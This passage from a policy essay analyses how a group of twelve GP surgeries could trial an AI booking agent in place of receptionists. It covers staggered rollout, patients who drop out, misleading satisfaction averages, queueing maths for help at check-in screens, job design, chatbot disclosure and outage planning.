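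The surgeries could copy this design. After measuring everything at all twelve for two months, the group would switch two surgeries a month to the agent, in an order drawn by lot. It would hold the last two back for an extra six months to compare the others with. The analysis would leave out each surgery's first month with the agent, although somebody should watch for emergencies during that month. Alternatively, the group could switch six surgeries chosen at random and leave the other six alone for a year, which is simpler to analyse but delays the change at half the sites.

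The group should keep the receptionists employed on other work until the results are in, or it will have nobody to send back if the trial goes badly.

### Counting the people who stop coming

In 2007 Indiana began paying IBM to process welfare applications by phone and online, replacing face-to-face help from local caseworkers. The system worked so badly that Indiana stopped the rollout in 2009, after it had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these counties with the rest. A year after the change, enrolment was 15% lower for food assistance, 24% lower for cash aid to families and 4% lower for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Four years after the system had gone and face-to-face help had returned, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower.

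Overall totals didn't show who these people were. The system mostly put less needy people off applying, but needier people dropped out at renewal, when recipients had to prove again that they qualified. A surgery should likewise look at new patients separately from those who need a repeat prescription every month.

Indiana's call centres were overwhelmed, so its results show the effect of automating badly. But people can also drop out when phone and online services keep running normally. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, found that closing a local welfare office in British Columbia reduced the number of people in the area on ordinary welfare by 11.5%. The number on disability assistance fell by only 1.6%, which could have been chance. By contrast, Deshpande and Li (2017), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found large and lasting falls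 in the number of people on disability benefits when American Social Security offices closed. Managers therefore can't assume they know which users will drop out.

The surgeries should follow everyone who was on their lists before the change, whether or not they get in touch afterwards. Useful outcomes to track include lapsed prescriptions, abandoned calls and visits to emergency departments. A fall in appointments is ambiguous, because the agent may have solved some patients' minor problems. To find out, someone could ring a random sample of the patients who have stopped getting in touch.

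### When satisfaction rises because people have left

A satisfaction survey reaches only those who still use the service. Suppose 1,000 patients rate a surgery out of 10 before and after the agent arrives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who find the agent easy | 850, scoring 7 | 850, scoring 8 |
| Patients who struggle with it | 150, scoring 7 | 50, scoring 5 |
| Patients who have stopped coming | None | 100, whom nobody asks |
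| Average score | 7.0 | 7.8 |

The average rises by 0.8 even though the surgery has lost a tenth of its patients, and it would have risen by less if those patients had stayed and complained.

Social Security's phone figures have similar gaps. The agency announced that its "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September (Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*). The auditors found the 7 minutes accurate, but the agency had counted callers who accepted a callback as waiting zero minutes. In September, people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about an hour. About 25 million calls that year ended without service, and the average left out those callers' waits.

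The agency's survey was no better, because the agency didn't send it to callers who had dealt only with the automated system. Of the callers who responded, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact.

The surgeries need separate results for disabled, older and anxious patients because small groups barely affect an average. If one patient in twenty has a disability that makes the agent hard to use, and 30% of them stop coming, the surgery loses only 1.5% of its patients, which is within a two-point limit. The surgeries should therefore set a limit for each group before the trial. They can identify anxious patients by asking everyone a few questions about their worries before introducing the agent, since the agent may change the answers.

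Results for small groups will be imprecise even with all twelve surgeries combined. The surgery group could supplement these results by paying disabled people to try to book an appointment and report what happened, as Britain's rail regulator did with train journeys.

### How many screens can one person look after?

If the group keeps someone to help patients at the check-in screens, it has to decide how many screens she should cover. Suppose patients at each screen need help six times an hour, for an average of 1.5 minutes each time. With three screens, she gets 18 requests an hour, which take 27 minutes, so she is busy 45% of the time. With six screens, she is busy 90% of the time, which a manager might consider efficient.

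For a simple queue with one server, the mean wait before help begins is

*1.5 minutes × share of time busy ÷ share of time free*

| Screens | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 1.2 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 2.3 minutes |
| 5 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

Doubling the screens makes the wait eleven times as long. Seven screens would create 63 minutes of work an hour, so the queue would keep growing. The average also hides long waits, since with six screens a third of those who need help wait more than 15 minutes.

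The formula assumes that requests come at random, that most are short but a few are much longer, that she takes people in order and that nobody gives up. If every request took exactly 1.5 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The formula also assumes that a stuck patient steps aside so the next one can use the screen. If stuck patients stay put, a blocked screen can't produce more requests, and the mean wait with six screens is only about a minute and a half. But then nearly a quarter of the screens are out of use at any moment, and patients queue at the door.

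Two people who share all six screens would cut the mean wait to about 25 seconds. That is much better than giving each of them three screens of her own, because either can help when the other is busy.

The same calculation applies to remote staff. One person answering the phone for all twelve surgeries would cost each surgery only £1.50 an hour. But if each surgery sends her three requests an hour, she also gets 36 an hour, and callers wait as long as patients at the six screens.

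### Writing the job description

Staff in the old reception job dealt with easy and hard requests, while the new one consists almost entirely of people whom the agent has failed. Simply leaving a receptionist in place would be an example of what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. (The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".)

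She needs the authority to fix common problems. For example, she should be able to correct the agent's bookings and give out two urgent appointments a day that the agent can't book or change. When she can't solve something, she should know which doctor or manager must answer and by when.

The person at the screens should have no other duties during that time, as some of the new rules for shops require. Someone who is busy 90% of the time has six minutes an hour to spare, and a little filing would use them up.

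In the studies that Ban and colleagues reviewed, receptionists were confident about office work but anxious about prescriptions and test results, for which they had little preparation. The group should therefore either train her for these tasks or give them to a nurse. It should also pay her more, because her job will be harder. Raising her pay by a third would cost £6 an hour, which could come from the £18 an hour saved for each of the other receptionists who leaves.

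*Understanding the contextual and causal factors shaping the work of receptionists* cites reports that patients are increasingly aggressive towards receptionists. A receptionist should be able to end an abusive conversation and call a colleague, so she should not work alone in the building. Shorter waits should also help. To protect her from unfair blame, the surgery needs to record what the agent told each patient and promise that she can report the agent's faults without risk to her job.

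Patients should know whether they are talking to a person. From 1 January 2027, large companies in California must say when a customer service representative is a chatbot. They must also make a good-faith effort to connect anyone who asks to a human within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment (Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026)). The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Faisal's *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (2026)). A British surgery could adopt the same standard voluntarily and add a sign at the desk listing what the receptionist can change.

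### When to phase a role out

One person may have several roles, so the group should set a separate condition for ending each role. The nurse who checks the agent's urgent bookings has a control role. She could stop checking them once the agent's errors had stayed below an agreed level for, say, six months that included a busy winter.

Reassurance needs a different test, because counting how many people ask for help can mislead. Hardly anyone in Kinch's investment study used the chat, but offering it still helped. Fear of a new machine also often fades, so the group should wait until patients have had several months to get used to the agent. It should then withdraw the offer of a person at some randomly chosen surgeries and see whether anxious patients there stop booking.

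A person who provides care should stay until something else meets the need, such as a check-in screen that a blind patient can use alone. Someone must be able to correct the agent as long as it makes decisions about patients, though that person could work elsewhere. If the group is keeping a receptionist mainly to spare her a layoff, it can say so openly and not replace her when she retires.

Whichever jobs they cut, the surgeries need a way to cope when the agent stops working. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, and Claude was down for nearly three hours, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Backspace sells telephone services to businesses, so it benefits from worry about outages, but the problem is real. In three hours, twelve surgeries with 30 patients an hour each would have more than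 1,000 requests to deal with. Some staff must still know how to book by hand and should practise doing it.

### When kindness hides a bad system

A kind and friendly receptionist can keep a poor booking system in use longer than it should be. If she quietly corrects 40 wrong bookings a day, few patients complain, and the agent seems to managers to work. She is then filling an unrecorded control role as well as comforting patients.

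The group can prevent this by having her note the cause each time she rescues someone, which should take a few seconds. The department that runs the agent would get monthly totals and pay for the time she spent on its mistakes, giving it a reason to fix them. If better screens cut requests for help from six an hour to three, she could look after all six while busy only 45% of the time. The mean wait would fall from 13.5 minutes to 1.2, and she would have time to sit with a patient who had just had bad news.
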